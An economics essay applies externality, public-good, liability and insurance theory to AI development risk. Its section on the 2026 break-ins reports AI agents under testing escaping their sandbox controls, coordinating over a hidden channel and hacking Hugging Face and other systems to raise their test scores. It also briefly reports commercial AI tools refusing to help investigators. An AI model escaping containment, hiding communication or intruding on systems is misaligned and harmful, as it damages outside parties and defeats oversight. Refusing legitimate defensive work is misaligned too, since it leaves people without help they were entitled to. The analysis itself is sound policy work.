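# External costs, underpriced risk and public goods in AI development

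## The economics of external costs and public goods

An external cost, or negative externality, is a cost that an activity imposes on people other than its producers and customers, and that its price does not include. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that no supplier can practicably stop anyone from using. Economists use the first idea to explain why unregulated industries pollute too much, and the second to explain why private buyers pay for too little defence, street lighting and basic research. Both ideas now appear in arguments about artificial intelligence. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, usually called frontier developers, pay only part of the cost when those systems harm other people, and collect only part of the benefit when they make the systems safer. Economists infer that these developers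 will take too much risk and supply too little shared safety work, even without competitive pressure.

### Private, external and social cost

Suppose a dye factory is next door to a laundry. The private cost of the dye is what the factory's owner pays for coal, wages and machinery. The external cost is the damage the factory's smoke does to the laundry's washing. The social cost is the sum of the two.

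Suppose dye sells for $10 a batch, which is also what a batch is worth to the last buyer. The smoke from each batch costs the laundry $3. Each extra batch costs the factory owner more to make than the one before.

| Batch | Price | Private cost | Owner's gain | Smoke damage | Gain after damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | $4 | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| Second | $10 | $6 | $4 | $3 | $1 |
| Third | $10 | $8 | $2 | $3 | –$1 |
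| Fourth | $10 | $9 | $1 | $3 | –$2 |
| Fifth | $10 | $11 | –$1 | $3 | –$4 |

The owner makes four batches, because each of the first four earns him something. He gains $13 and the laundry loses $12, so together they are $1 better off than if the factory had stood idle. Had he stopped at two, he would have gained $10 and the laundry would have lost $6, a joint gain of $4. The factory therefore produces twice as much as it should, not because the owner is malicious or careless, but because he responds only to his own costs. Two batches is still better than none, since closing the factory would spare the laundry the remaining $6 of damage but lose the owner his $10 gain.

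The classic treatment of this gap is *The Economics of Welfare*, by the British economist Arthur Pigou, first published in 1920. Pigou called such damage an "uncharged" disservice. He cited a 1918 comparison by the Manchester Air Pollution Advisory Board of weekly washing costs in 100 working-class houses in smoky Manchester and 100 in clean Harrogate. The Manchester households spent 7½ pence a week more on fuel and washing materials. Over the whole city that came to more than £290,000 a year, not counting the extra labour.

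Pigou proposed that the state charge producers for the costs they impose on others. Economists now call a charge equal to the external cost of one more unit a Pigouvian tax. In the example, the tax is $3 a batch, so the third batch costs the owner $11 but sells for $10, and he stops at two. He has internalised the external cost, which means that he bears it and therefore counts it when he decides. If the tax is on the smoke rather than the dye, he also has a reason to fit a filter whenever the filter costs less than the tax it saves. For activities that benefit outsiders without payment, Pigou proposed a bounty, or subsidy. He made an exception for activities such as commercial fraud, in which even the first pound spent does net harm. He thought a tax could improve matters in those cases, but only prohibition would be a complete remedy. Proposals to tax AI risk start from Pigou's idea of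 charging for external costs.

### Coase's reply

For forty years, most economists who considered external costs took roughly Pigou's approach. Ronald Coase challenged it in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), observing that harm of this kind is reciprocal. In one of his cases, a London confectioner had worked his mortars for decades before a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen and found that the noise kept him from listening to his patients' chests. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. But the harm depended on both men's activities, and sparing the doctor meant hurting the confectioner, so the economic question was which loss was greater.

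He then showed that the parties can often find this out for themselves. If the law lets the dye factory's owner emit as much smoke as he likes, the laundry would pay up to $3 to prevent a batch. The fourth batch earns the owner only $1 and the third only $2, so both sides gain if the laundry pays him not to make them. The second earns him $4, which is more than the laundry would pay, so output falls to two batches. If the laundry instead has a right to clean air, the owner must buy permission at $3 or more a batch. That is worthwhile only for the first two batches, so output is again two. The legal right determines who pays whom, which matters a good deal to the parties, but it doesn't change the amount of smoke.

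Bargaining can also reach solutions that a simple rule of compensation misses, because the victim is sometimes the person who can avoid the harm most cheaply. Coase imagined a farmer who clears $2 a year from a crop, before counting $3 of damage by a neighbour's cattle. If the neighbour merely compensates him for the damage, the farmer keeps planting, even though the two of them together lose $1 a year. If they can bargain, the neighbour will offer the farmer between $2 and $3 a year to leave the land idle, and both will be better off.

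The Chicago economist George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook, and economists have disagreed since then about what it claims. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, counted dozens of versions, many inconsistent with one another. He offered one that he considers valid, in which resources end up in efficient use however the law first distributes the rights, provided that people are rational and transactions cost nothing. A stronger claim is that every distribution of rights leads to the same efficient outcome. This requires further conditions, including that wealth does not limit what people can offer. A poor household, for example, might refuse $5 to put up with smoke but be unable to pay $3 to stop it.

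Coase also did not mean the theorem as a description of actual markets. On Medema's reading, he used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction to show that Pigou's taxes were unnecessary in the frictionless world of economic theory, and to prepare for the part of the article he cared about, on what happens when bargaining is costly. In that case, the parties have to find one another, state terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it.

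Those costs are small when the smoke harms one laundry but prohibitive when it harms a city. At 7½ pence a week, a Manchester household lost a little over £1 12s a year to smoke from a great many chimneys, and no household would negotiate with every mill owner in Lancashire over that. Strategic behaviour makes bargaining harder still. If the factories hold the right to smoke, each household does best to let its neighbours pay, since it will get the same clean air without contributing. If the households hold the right, a factory needs the consent of every one of them, and the last to sign can demand nearly all of the gain. Bargaining also leaves out victims who do not know whose smoke is hurting them and those who are not yet born.

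Coase accepted much of this, and thought government regulation was particularly likely to help where, as with smoke, the harm reaches many people. He added that officials are fallible and administration is expensive, so the best course is sometimes to do nothing. His argument therefore weakens the case for a tax more when the parties are few and known to each other than when there are millions of victims.

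### Public goods

A household that benefits from clean air while leaving its neighbours to pay for it is free riding on a public good. Two properties of clean air make this possible. It is non-rival, meaning that one person's breathing leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can practicably keep it from people who have not paid. A good can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, which gives four types.

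| | Suppliers can exclude non-payers | Suppliers cannot exclude non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common resource: fish in the open sea |
| **One person's use leaves no less for others** | Club good: an encrypted television channel | Public good: national defence |

Markets fail differently for each type of good. They do supply club goods, because owners can charge for entry, but the charge keeps out some people who could have been admitted at no cost. Common resources are overused. In a fishery, each boat takes fish that other boats would have caught, which is an external cost like the one the laundry bore. Public goods are undersupplied because their providers cannot collect payment from most of the people who benefit.

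Pure public goods are rare. James Buchanan, who developed the economic theory of clubs, conceded in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* that the orthodox definition is "highly restrictive". Technology and law can also change which category a good belongs to. Encryption turns broadcasting into a club good, and a patent temporarily does something similar to an invention. Pigou had already named scientific research as the most important of the unpaid services, since its useful results turn up in unexpected places and often nobody can patent them or keep them secret.

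The rule for how much of a public good to provide comes from a 1954 paper by Paul Samuelson, which he described as a mathematical account of a theory going back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. According to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (2009), the paper was strongly criticised but still entered almost every textbook. The rule follows from a contrast he set out in a 1955 sequel, quoted at length in KEI's collection of definitions, *Social Goods*. The amounts of a private good that people consume add up to the total, whereas each person's consumption of a public good, such as an outdoor circus or national defence, equals the total. He called this an extreme case and expected most real cases to be blends.

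Since everyone consumes the same unit, the value of one more unit is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. The Samuelson condition is to go on providing the good until that sum has fallen to the cost of one more unit:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, meaning the most that person would pay for one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost. For example, three farms might sit behind one flood bank. The first foot of height is worth $50,000 to each farm, the second $30,000 and the third $10,000, and each foot costs $75,000 to build. The three farms' combined values for each foot are $150,000, $90,000 and $30,000, so only the first two feet are worth building.

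No farm will build the first foot alone, since it would pay $75,000 for a benefit of $50,000. If all three farmers are honest and split the bill for two feet, each pays $50,000 for protection worth $80,000 and comes out $30,000 ahead. If one farmer claims not to mind floods, the other two will still build one foot, which is worth $100,000 to them, but not the second, which is worth only $60,000. The farmer who lied then gets $50,000 of protection for nothing, which is better than the $30,000 gain from honesty. If all three reason this way, no bank is built. Samuelson saw that taxing people according to the benefit they report does not solve the problem, because each then has an incentive to understate that benefit.

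Three farmers who know one another may well overcome this shortfall by talking, but it grows with the number of people who benefit. If a thousand people would gain equally from a precaution, a person among them deciding whether to buy it counts only a thousandth of its benefit.

### A precaution as a public good

Too much of an external cost and too little of a public good are often the same problem described in two ways. Pigou listed smoke among the harms for which nobody pays, and the prevention of smoke among the services for which nobody pays. A filter on the dye factory's chimney cleans the air for every household downwind. The cleaner air is a public good because no household uses it up and the owner cannot withhold it from those who refuse to contribute. An owner who does not install the filter imposes an external cost on all of them. Pigou observed that some smoke-prevention equipment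 would pay for itself in saved fuel, and that the general interest requires factories to use it beyond the point at which it pays.

*Private Good, Externality, Public Good*, a 1970 journal paper, derives the efficiency condition for a public good as a special case of the condition for an externality in consumption. In this special case, the effect reaches everyone in the same amount.

Describing the smoke as an external cost suggests that the factory should pay, while describing clean air as a public good suggests that everyone who breathes it should, usually through general taxation. Some public goods, such as a published design for a better filter, have no polluter who is an obvious payer. A charge on smoke gives the factory owner good reason to fit a filter, but much less reason to invent a better one and share the design with his rivals.

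### What a risk costs before anything happens

Smoke does damage every day, but many activities instead impose a small chance of a large accident and harm nobody in most years. The usual way to price such a risk is by its expected harm, which is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible harm by its size and adding the results.

Suppose a plant storing ammonia has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that would do $60 million of damage. The expected harm is $60,000 a year. If there is also a 1 in 10 chance of a minor spill costing $100,000, that adds $10,000. A single plant will have no major leak in most years, but a thousand such plants will average one a year between them. If each plant pays $60,000 into a common fund, the fund takes in $60 million a year, enough on average to cover the damage from major leaks. Insurers set premiums on this principle, adding a margin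 for expenses and profit.

Now suppose that only $6 million of the damage from a major leak would fall on the plant's owner and the other $54 million on the town. A safety valve that halves the chance of a leak costs $20,000 a year and reduces total expected harm by $30,000 a year, so it is worth buying. But it reduces the owner's own expected loss by only $3,000, so he does not buy it. The town bears an expected loss of $54,000 a year without compensation. A risk is underpriced when the party creating it pays less than the expected harm to others. If the owner had to pay $54,000 a year, and half that with the valve fitted, he would fit it. The charge can be a tax, an insurance premium or the prospect of a lawsuit, as long as he takes it into account when deciding whether to buy the valve.

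Expected harm is a simplification. People who dislike risk would pay more than $54,000 to eliminate this one, and the calculation needs a defensible probability. That probability is hard to estimate from past accidents when they are rare. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of disaster will get through a decade without one about 99 times in 100, with or without the valve.

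## Which costs of AI fall on people outside the transaction

The owner of the ammonia plant bore a tenth of the damage from a major leak, and the town bore the rest. The share of an AI system's damage that its developer bears depends on who the victims are. Prices and reputation already give the developer much of the incentive that a tax would to avoid harming some victims, but almost no incentive to avoid harming others.

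### Who bears the harm

Some harm falls on the developer itself. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Such damage is a private cost. A developer that foresees the damage will spend up to $1 million to prevent $1 million of expected loss, even if no regulator requires it to.

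Developers bear the cost of harm to paying customers through lower prices. If an accounting firm expects a chatbot's mistakes to cost it $200 a year for each user, it will pay $200 less a year for each subscription, and the developer profits from any fix that costs less than that. This works only for mistakes that customers know about. They notice a wrong invoice within days, but they may not notice for years that a system has leaked their files. Economists usually treat such hidden harms as an information problem rather than an external cost, since the customer is a party to the sale and could in principle bargain for better terms.

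Third parties cannot bargain over the terms of a sale. When a boy uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, her distress does not reduce what he will pay for the tool. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote about such images to Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, datasets and applications. The committee asked how people could notify the company that somebody had used a tool on its platform to make intimate images of them. It also asked about the roles of the platform, the tool's operator, the developer of the underlying model and any outside service provider in preventing misuse. Each of these four parties can plausibly argue that another should have prevented the harm.

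Other harms are spread across so many people that they have no particular victim. If AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task step by step on its own) make hacking more common, every hospital, bank and school will spend a little more on security. AI developers' prices reflect almost none of this cost, because a customer faces the same risk of attack whichever developer they buy from. A failure of the payments system would be a larger harm of the same type.

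People not yet born would bear most of the loss from human extinction, or from a lesser catastrophe that left the world permanently poorer. They cannot buy, sue or vote, so a developer considers their interests only as far as living people care about them and act on that concern.

A developer that harms any of these groups may lose customers, recruits and investors, so concern for its reputation can make it take the harm into account even if it never compensates the victims. If a company's shares are worth $500 billion, a 0.2% fall costs its owners $1 billion. But these losses depend more on publicity than on damage. A developer may lose more from a dramatic break-in at a well-known company than the victim does, while it loses almost nothing from a slow rise in everyone's security spending.

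### The break-ins of 2026

The clearest recent examples of external cost come from testing rather than from products customers bought. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. The models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing a legal complaint, that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages over a hidden channel. About 700 of them joined the attack, looking for data that would improve their test scores. In an interview printed in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, spoke of 17,000 actions in four and a half days.

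Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. No product's price could have covered the company's losses, because the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI used only internally.

Nobody appears to have published a total for what the attack cost Hugging Face. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) lists the usual costs for a company in this position: staff time, outside help, new credentials, rebuilt systems and perhaps interrupted service. The victim sees only what happened on its own machines, so it may have to start rebuilding before it knows what the agents touched. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said that the agents stole no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

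OpenAI told a security conference that it had spent 3 million hours of processor time investigating the incident. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that infrastructure experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, and considers $7 million a safe bet. Even if OpenAI took the processor time from its research budget instead of buying more, it still bore a cost, because it gave up the research those processors would otherwise have done. Forlini adds that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its handling of the affair would probably affect the price. OpenAI therefore bore part of the cost of its accident, but its investigation of what its own agents had done helps the victims only as far as it shares what it learns.

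Delangue asked OpenAI for the full records of what the agents did and for $100 million of computing power. Jacobs explains in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that he wanted the computing power for outside researchers building security tools. The figure is therefore not an estimate of Hugging Face's loss. By late July OpenAI was helping with the forensic investigation but had not publicly agreed to either request. In early August Delangue said only that the two companies were having good talks. He also ruled out a lawsuit, saying that Hugging Face had about 200 staff and neither the resources nor the wish for long court battles with the largest developers. He made these remarks in a CNN interview, which a Russian news site covered in *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). Hugging Face was unusually well placed to demand payment,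 since the attacker had confessed and the whole industry was watching, but at that point neither company had announced any payment.

On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. According to a CNBC report cited by Constantin, this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. The non-profit seeks no damages and Hugging Face is not a party, so a victory might change OpenAI's future conduct but would not cover the losses from the break-in. The non-profit argues that it has a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, which amounts to a claim that it too bore an external cost.

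By the end of July, OpenAI had found that its agents had breached four services besides Hugging Face in the same incident. The complaint also lists a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and intrusions into Australian government websites. When agents enter a government's systems, taxpayers fund the clean-up and citizens bear the loss if their records leak. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, investigated its own systems after the Hugging Face breach and found three unrelated break-ins by its own AI. Forlini calls the problem industry-wide. When reporters asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company's agents had hacked further systems, he said they could have. Some victims may not yet know about the break-ins, and until they do, they cannot ask anyone to pay for the damage.

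Some of this risk looks avoidable. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Delangue told Forlini he was not sure why any frontier developer would not monitor its agents' logs constantly. Such judgments are easier in hindsight, and security experts also told Forlini that break-ins would probably continue, because nobody can predict every weakness an advanced system will find. As with the safety valve on the ammonia plant, the developer would have paid for closer monitoring, and much of the benefit would have gone to other people.

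The break-in did not obviously reduce Hugging Face's value. About seven weeks later, the chip maker Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for about $13 billion. The year before, Hugging Face had turned down an investment that valued it at $7 billion, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026). But a company's value can rise for many reasons while it is also paying to repair damage it did nothing to cause.

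These incidents are good evidence that developers' experiments impose costs on outsiders, but poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) observes that measuring such failures helps engineers build protections but gives no rate for a future disaster. Delangue, whose company was the victim, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. Calculating the expected harm of a large AI disaster therefore requires assuming a probability, as the following example does.

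### A release with and without testing

Suppose a developer is about to release a new system that will earn it $4 billion and give users $6 billion of benefit beyond what they pay. There is a 1% chance that the system will cause a disaster costing outsiders $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. The developer can first spend $1 billion on testing, which has an 80% chance of finding any dangerous flaw in time to fix it. That cuts the chance of disaster to 0.2% and the expected harm to $2 billion.

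| | Without testing | With testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's earnings | $4bn | $4bn |
| Further benefit to users | $6bn | $6bn |
| Cost of testing | $0 | –$1bn |
| Expected harm to outsiders | –$10bn | –$2bn |
| **Society's gain** | **$0** | **$7bn** |
| **Gain to a developer that ignores outside harm** | **$4bn** | **$3bn** |

Without testing, the release has no net value to society, because the developer and its users gain $10 billion while outsiders lose an expected $10 billion. Testing costs $1 billion and prevents $8 billion of expected harm, but a developer that ignores harm to outsiders will skip it because it adds nothing to the developer's earnings. There is a 99% chance that no disaster will occur, in which case skipping the test will look like a sound decision that saved $1 billion.

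The developer would have reason to test even if it bore only part of the harm. If it bore a share *s* of any harm, testing would save it an expected *s* × $8 billion, which exceeds the $1 billion cost of testing when *s* is above one-eighth. For a small accident, lost reputation might well cost a developer an eighth of the damage or more. For an accident that did $1 trillion of damage, an eighth would be $125 billion, which few companies could pay.

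Proposals for regulation often assume this gap between private and social gain. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin by requiring developers to follow broad safety principles under close supervision. This advice rests partly on the assumptions that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices and that their incentives do not match the public interest. The developer in the example fits both, since it knows how to look for the flaw but has no financial reason to do so. Critics of the economic argument dispute the assumption about incentives. Some say that developers share the gravest risk with everyone else, and others say that AI brings outsiders more benefit than harm.

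### Would developers not die too?

A factory owner can avoid his own smoke by living upwind, but an AI system that killed everyone would also kill the people who built it, their families and their shareholders. On one view, the gravest risk of AI is therefore hardly an external cost. Developers who understood the risk would, on this view, have no reason to take it, so those who take it must be mistaken about the danger, and the remedy is to improve their knowledge rather than to tax them.

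Developers do bear some of this cost, but their part is small. Suppose a precaution costs a company $1 billion and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, before counting anyone not yet born. Few public health programmes are that cheap. Now suppose the decision belongs to a founder who owns 2% of the company. His share of the $1 billion is $20 million, and in return his own chance of dying falls by 1 in 10,000. Even if he would pay $1 million for that reduction, far more than most people could, he will turn the precaution down. If he values the lives of a partner and three children as highly as his own, the figure rises to $5 million, which is still well below $20 million.

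The founder's answer changes if the danger is greater. Suppose the precaution removes a 1 in 100 chance of extinction for the same $1 billion. At the same rate, it is worth $100 million to him for his own life alone, so he would pay his $20 million. His break-even point is a risk of 1 in 500. For the world as a whole, the precaution would be worth buying at any risk above 1 in 80,000, even if people would pay only $10,000 for each life saved. A selfish and perfectly informed founder would therefore run risks between 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 500 that everyone else would pay him not to run.

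So the objection is strongest when developers believe the danger is large, and it weakens quickly as their estimates fall. Optimistic developers will estimate the risk to be lower than other people do. Some may also knowingly accept a chance of death in exchange for wealth, fame or the hope of a cure for ageing. Mountain climbers make a comparable bargain, but AI developers would also be risking the lives of 8 billion other people.

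The objection also applies only to extinction. OpenAI's staff were in no danger when their agents entered Hugging Face, and the developer in the worked example would survive a $1 trillion disaster and release another system. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals in several countries, or an epidemic that killed millions, would leave most AI executives alive, and other people would bear most of the cost.

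A charge for expected harm would give developers a reason to find out how dangerous their systems are, which partly answers the argument that the real problem is ignorance. Much of that argument is right, because nobody can confidently predict what a widely used AI system will do over decades, and a charge cannot make developers take precautions that nobody has thought of. But how much a developer knows depends partly on how much it spends on finding out. In the example, the $1 billion round of testing would help show whether the system is dangerous, but the developer has no financial reason to run it because the answer is worth $8 billion to outsiders and nothing to the developer.

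### Do the benefits to others cancel the harm?

Hugging Face received help as well as damage from AI developers it had not hired. Jacobs reports that commercial AI tools refused to help its staff analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The model reviewed the attackers' roughly 17,000 actions and helped contain the breach. Delangue said his company used a version that Nvidia had improved. Pigou proposed a bounty for this kind of unpaid service.

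Innovation in general produces large benefits of this kind. In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value of their new products and methods, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They keep about 7% at first, but their advantage then wears away. The estimate covers private business outside farming since the Second World War. Nordhaus used it to question the stock prices of the late 1990s. "New economy" companies gained around $6 trillion in value between 1995 and 2000, which would have been plausible if they could keep something like 90% of the value they created.

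His figure is only a rough guide to external benefits, because much of the other 98% goes to customers, who are not outsiders, in the form of products worth more than they cost. It is also an average over half a century, and AI developers may keep a larger or smaller share. But a developer ignores gains to customers and outsiders alike, because it cannot collect either. If innovators usually receive a fiftieth of the value they create, there is a serious case that they innovate too little and that governments should subsidise them.

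If we round the estimate to 2% and apply it to the worked example, the developer's $4 billion implies that the release is worth $200 billion in total instead of $10 billion. After expected harm, society gains $190 billion without testing and $197 billion with it. The release is now well worth making either way, but testing still adds $7 billion, as before. The release produces the $200 billion whether or not the developer tests, so that value cannot be a reason to skip the test. The developer still compares $4 billion with $3 billion and skips it.

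A subsidy for releasing the system would not help either. If the government paid the developer $5 billion for the release, the developer would gain $9 billion without testing and $8 billion with it. The developer's payoff must depend on the risk to change its decision about testing. If the developer had to pay an amount equal to the expected harm, it would lose $6 billion by releasing the system untested and gain $1 billion by testing first, so it would test and then release.

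External benefits do matter to the decision whether to release at all. If the total benefit is the original $10 billion, but testing can cut the chance of disaster only to 0.5%, expected harm is $5 billion. A developer that had to pay for this harm as well as for testing would lose $2 billion on the release and abandon it, although society would have gained $4 billion. A charge on its own can therefore stop a release that is worth having. Adding a subsidy for the external benefit, while keeping the charge, solves this problem. With a $6 billion subsidy, the developer gains $4 billion if it tests and nothing if it does not.

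Large benefits also weaken the case for a precaution that delays them. Suppose that the $200 billion arrives at a steady $20 billion a year for ten years, and that every month of delay loses a month of benefit for good. A test that delayed the release by a little over four months would then cost society as much as it saved. If the benefit were only $10 billion over the same ten years, the delay would have to last seven years to cancel the savings. The benefits of fast AI development are therefore a good argument against slow tests, but not against log monitoring, which can run while development continues.

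Sometimes the same act causes both benefit and harm, and no precaution can separate them. Discussing the model that helped his company, Wolf said that the properties that make open models useful to defenders can also help attackers. Delangue thinks wide access favours defenders on balance. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot keep the model from hostile users while leaving it available to security teams. A regulator deciding whether to tax or subsidise that publication would have to estimate both effects and subtract one from the other.

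## Why markets charge too little for AI risk

A developer could face a charge for risk without any new tax or regulation. It might expect to pay damages in court, its insurers might raise its premiums, or investors might demand a higher return on its debt or shares. If any of these costs rose with the expected harm to outsiders, the developer in the testing example would have a reason to run the test. Each cost reflects some risk, but none reflects much of the harm from a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth.

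### Damages and the judgment-proof problem

Suppose every victim of the $1 trillion disaster sues the developer and wins in full, but the developer has only $50 billion to lose. Paying the first $50 billion bankrupts it, so its owners lose the same amount whether the court awards $51 billion or $1 trillion. Releasing the system untested therefore costs the developer an expected $0.5 billion, from a 1% chance of losing $50 billion. Testing first reduces this expected loss to $0.1 billion. The test costs $1 billion and saves the developer only $0.4 billion, so the developer skips it, although it would prevent $8 billion of expected harm.

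Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full award judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens deterrence. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat a possible judgment of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In Shavell's model, a person spends an amount *x* on care, and an accident that does damage *L* then happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Society does best when the person chooses *x* to minimise the cost of care plus the expected damage:

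*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

But a person who owns only *y*, and who cares only about average gains and losses, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. If *y* is less than *L*, each extra dollar of care saves him less than it saves everyone together, so he spends too little on care, or nothing if he owns little enough.

Someone who can lose no more than their assets may also take up activities they should avoid. Shavell imagined an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million. In the testing example, the untested release is worth nothing to society, but the developer still expects to gain $3.5 billion, since it earns $4 billion and its expected loss is only $0.5 billion.

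The developer's decision about testing depends on how much it has to lose.

| Developer has to lose | Expected loss without testing | Expected loss with testing | Saving from a $1bn test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50bn | $0.5bn | $0.1bn | $0.4bn |
| $125bn | $1.25bn | $0.25bn | $1bn |
| $500bn | $5bn | $1bn | $4bn |
| $1tn | $10bn | $2bn | $8bn |

The break-even point is again an eighth of the damage, or $125 billion. A negligence rule, under which a court awards damages only if the developer failed to take reasonable precautions, lowers that figure to $100 billion if the court counts testing as reasonable. A developer that tests then owes nothing even when disaster follows, so testing removes its whole 1% chance of ruin instead of four-fifths of it. Shavell proved the general result that people start to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability.

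Both figures apply only if victims always sue and win, but Hugging Face declined to sue even though OpenAI had admitted responsibility. If courts made the developer pay in only one case in four, then under strict liability the developer would test only if at least $500 billion were at stake.

The developer's shareholders risk even less than the developer does. Limited liability means that a person who paid $10,000 for shares can lose that money but not her house, however much damage the company does. Without this protection, few people would invest in companies they do not run, but it also gives investors a reason to prefer dangerous projects. Suppose the developer with $50 billion can build either a safe system that earns $5 billion or a more powerful one that earns $6 billion and has a 1% chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster. Shareholders do better with the powerful system because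 they expect $5.5 billion from it after allowing for bankruptcy. If the company had to pay for all the harm, they would expect to lose $4 billion. A company can limit its losses further by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

Some real developers have more money than this one. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and raised more than $100 billion when it listed on the stock market in November. Its September holdings alone would put it just above the $125 billion threshold. But it had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If a disaster bankrupted Anthropic, suppliers with unpaid contracts would compete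 with the victims for the same money. Even if the victims received all $131.8 billion, they would recover about 13 cents for each dollar of a $1 trillion loss.

One possible remedy is to let only companies with enough assets or insurance do dangerous work. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, pointed out that such rules can also keep out some poorer firms whose work is worth having.

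### Why insurers hold back

An insurer that covered the whole $1 trillion, and could see whether the developer had tested, would charge at least $10 billion for the untested system and $2 billion for the tested one. The developer would spend $1 billion on testing to save $8 billion in premiums. In Shavell's model, too, people who buy full cover from insurers who can observe their precautions take the efficient amount of care. When insurers cannot observe their precautions, cover makes people less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. An insurer can test a finished model fairly easily, but checking how closely a developer watches the agents in its own laboratory would be much harder.

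But the developer has little reason to buy this policy. Of the $10 billion premium, $9.5 billion would pay for losses beyond the $50 billion it owns, and victims would otherwise bear those losses. In Shavell's model, someone who cares only about average gains and losses never buys insurance against a judgment larger than his assets. A more cautious person buys it only if he owns enough to make it worthwhile.

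Few insurers would want to sell the policy either, because insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer will pay about ten claims in a typical year and almost never more than 20. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and a flaw in it would hit them all at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion, and otherwise owes nothing. Its average payout is still $10 million a year, but it must have $1 billion ready. If its investors want $50 million a year for putting that much money at risk, the premium rises from about $10,000 a company to about $60,000.

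Insurers handle hurricanes and earthquakes, which also hit many customers at once, by spreading the risk around the world. This works because a storm in Florida does not make an earthquake in Japan more likely. A flaw in a widely used AI model, however, could cause losses in both places at the same time.

Insurers also do not know how likely such a flaw is. If the annual chance of that $1 billion loss could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the fair premium could be anything from $100,000 to $10 million. An insurer that charges near the top of the range will lose customers who have good reason to think they are safe, leaving it with those who know they are at risk. More data would help, but by the time an insurer has watched one generation of models for a year, its customers may have moved to the next. Economists distinguish risk, which has known odds, from uncertainty, which does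 not. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* argues that AI threats are mostly of the uncertain kind, so neither buyers nor sellers of insurance know what the price should be.

### The insurance market in 2026

Many businesses that use AI may already have some insurance against its mistakes without meaning to buy it. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. This figure comes from an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times ran as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

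Insurers are gaining the option to exclude AI risks from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and was considering others for AI agents. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that counted 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by the middle of the year. Insurers may use the exclusions they file but do not have to, and the article describes the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called the exclusions a "backward step" in a letter to leading insurers and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

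Insurers don't price AI risk if they charge careful and careless customers the same, and they do this both under silent cover, where they pay for AI accidents, and under an exclusion, where they don't. Customers without cover may become more careful about which AI systems they buy, which would give developers a reason to make products that cause their users fewer losses. But that incentive applies only to losses users expect to bear themselves, so it does nothing for a hospital attacked by somebody else's agent.

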